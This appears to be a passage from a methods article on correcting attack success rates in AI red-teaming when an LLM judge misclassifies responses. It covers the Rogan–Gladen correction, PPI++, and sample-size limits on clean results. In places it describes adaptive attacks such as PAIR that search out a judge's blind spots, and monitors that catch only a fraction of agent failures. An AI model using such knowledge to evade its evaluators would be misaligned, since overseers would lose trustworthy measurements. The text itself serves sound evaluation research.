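The judge's ASR is 10%. Removing its false positives lowers this to 8%, but adding the roughly 45 successes it missed raises the estimated true rate to 12.5%. The figure of 45 is imprecise because it comes from only five successes found among the rejected responses, each counted as nine. Its 95% interval is about 15 to 102, which would put the true rate between 9.5% and 18%. Labelling more of the rejected responses would narrow this range.

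The accepted and rejected samples also need different weights. In the raw labels, the judge detected 80 of 85 real successes, a true positive rate of 94%. After scaling up the rejected sample, it detected 80 of about 125, or 64%. HarmBench drew its 600 responses by alternating between accepted and rejected ones. Its 93% agreement figure therefore applies to an even mix of verdicts, which few real attacks produce.

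Rejected responses matter most when the judge reports almost no successes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored agents handling customers' transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. According to the paper, a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently labelled some cases.

### Working back from the ASR

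Once human labels have supplied the judge's error rates, the tester can solve the error formula for the true success rate. Start from:

ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α) = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α

Subtracting FPR from both sides and dividing by TPR − FPR gives the Rogan–Gladen correction mentioned earlier:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the judge's measured ASR is 0.60, its TPR 0.90 and its FPR 0.30, then the true success rate is α = (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50, so the measured rate is 10 percentage points too high.

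Now suppose the tester had measured an FPR of 0.10 on ordinary responses, but the FPR was really 0.30 on the responses the attack found. The formula gives 0.50/0.80 = 0.625. The correction increases the overestimate from 10 percentage points in the raw figure to 12.5.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* presents the correction as unbiased even when the labelled responses come from a different source than the responses being scored. That holds if the two sources differ only in how common real successes are. The paper assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same because testers use the same judge and instructions in both cases. An attack that searches for the judge's mistakes breaks this assumption even though the judge is unchanged. The labels therefore have to come from the attack and target being scored, and they also have to match the unit of the attack success rate.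 If the rate counts goals, the tester needs error rates for the final verdict on each goal, not for single attempts.

Differences between targets can distort results similarly, even without any search. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it appeared 12.7 points less accurate when Mistral Large was the judge. Correcting both models' scores with the same pair of error rates widened that apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimated gap close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. The formula divides by TPR − FPR, which was only 0.09 for Gemma 3, so it magnified small errors about elevenfold.

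Even with the right labels, the correction isn't always worth using. Suppose people label 100 real successes and 100 failures to measure the error rates of the judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30. The formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* then gives a 95% interval for α of about 41% to 59%, however many verdicts the judge gives. If people instead labelled 200 random responses and the tester ignored the judge, the interval would be narrower, at 43% to 57%.

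Even in the most favourable case, α = 0.5, a judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures has to be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges the paper tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

### 200 labels and 2,000 verdicts

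A method called prediction-powered inference makes better use of a mediocre judge. The tester labels a random sample of the attack's responses and has the judge score both that sample and all the others. The version that Fiedler tested, PPI++, estimates the true rate as:

α ≈ human rate on the sample + λ·(judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose people label 48% of 200 responses as successes, while the judge accepts 57% of those 200 and 60% of 2,000 others. Because the judge accepts a smaller share of the labelled sample, that sample probably contains slightly too few successes, and the estimate should be a little above 48%. The weight λ sets how much of the 3-point difference to add. For a judge with the error rates above, the best value is about 0.63, which gives an estimate of 50%.

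Only the difference between the judge's two rates matters, so its overall leniency cancels out. A poor judge gets a λ near zero, which leaves the human figure almost unchanged. In this example, the margin of error is about ±5.6 points, compared with ±6.9 for the 200 labels alone. The gain is modest, but it doesn't depend on error rates measured on other data. Even so, PPI++ estimated Gemma 3's lead in biology at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, with an interval that excluded the true value.

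In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's TPR and FPR together from the human labels and the judge's verdicts. They restrict TPR and FPR to ranges that are plausible given the human labels, which adds a small bias but reduces random variation. When they also grouped responses by the judge's confidence, the mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than that of the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

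Both methods treat the labelled responses as a random sample of independent cases. Successive attempts in one PAIR conversation aren't independent, so testers should sample goals and label the final response for each.

### One leak and a clean sheet

Much of this work is unnecessary if the aim is only to show that a weakness exists. If the baker compares one answer with the recipe in the drawer and they match, the chatbot can leak the recipe, though one match doesn't show how often it does. This holds even if a biased judge guided the attacker to that answer and 99 other "successes" were false. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticisms, which concern comparisons of attack success rates.

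To support an attack success rate (ASR), they recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target and attack method, and correcting the ASR where the error rates differ substantially. Fiedler adds that each error rate needs a confidence interval. The labeling could be expensive, since testing five attacks on five targets with 200 labels per combination would take 5,000 labels.

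The size of a test also limits what it can establish. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what a tester can conclude from finding no harmful responses. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance that none of n independent prompts produces a harmful response is (1 − p)^n. If 520 prompts produce none, the 95% upper limit on p is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model that produces harm once in 1,000 prompts would still pass this test 59% of the time, and reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts.

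These limits apply to harm as the judge scores it. If the judge detects only a fifth of real successes, a limit of 0.57% on the success rate it reports becomes a limit of about 2.9% on the true rate.

Kaur still sees some value in clean results. A run of 520 clean prompts favours a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3.

Reports also have to state whether they are counting prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The model answered each prompt five times, so a reader can't work out from this figure what share of responses were judged more harmful.

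For an adaptive attack, the independent unit is the whole campaign. An attacker that sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, has run only one trial. A failed campaign is informative only if the same attack would probably have succeeded against a weaker model. Kaur therefore recommends running the attack on a model known to have the weakness, as a positive control. The tester also needs to estimate how often the attack appears to succeed against an acceptably safe model. If the attack's ASR is 90% against both kinds of model, it can't distinguish them.
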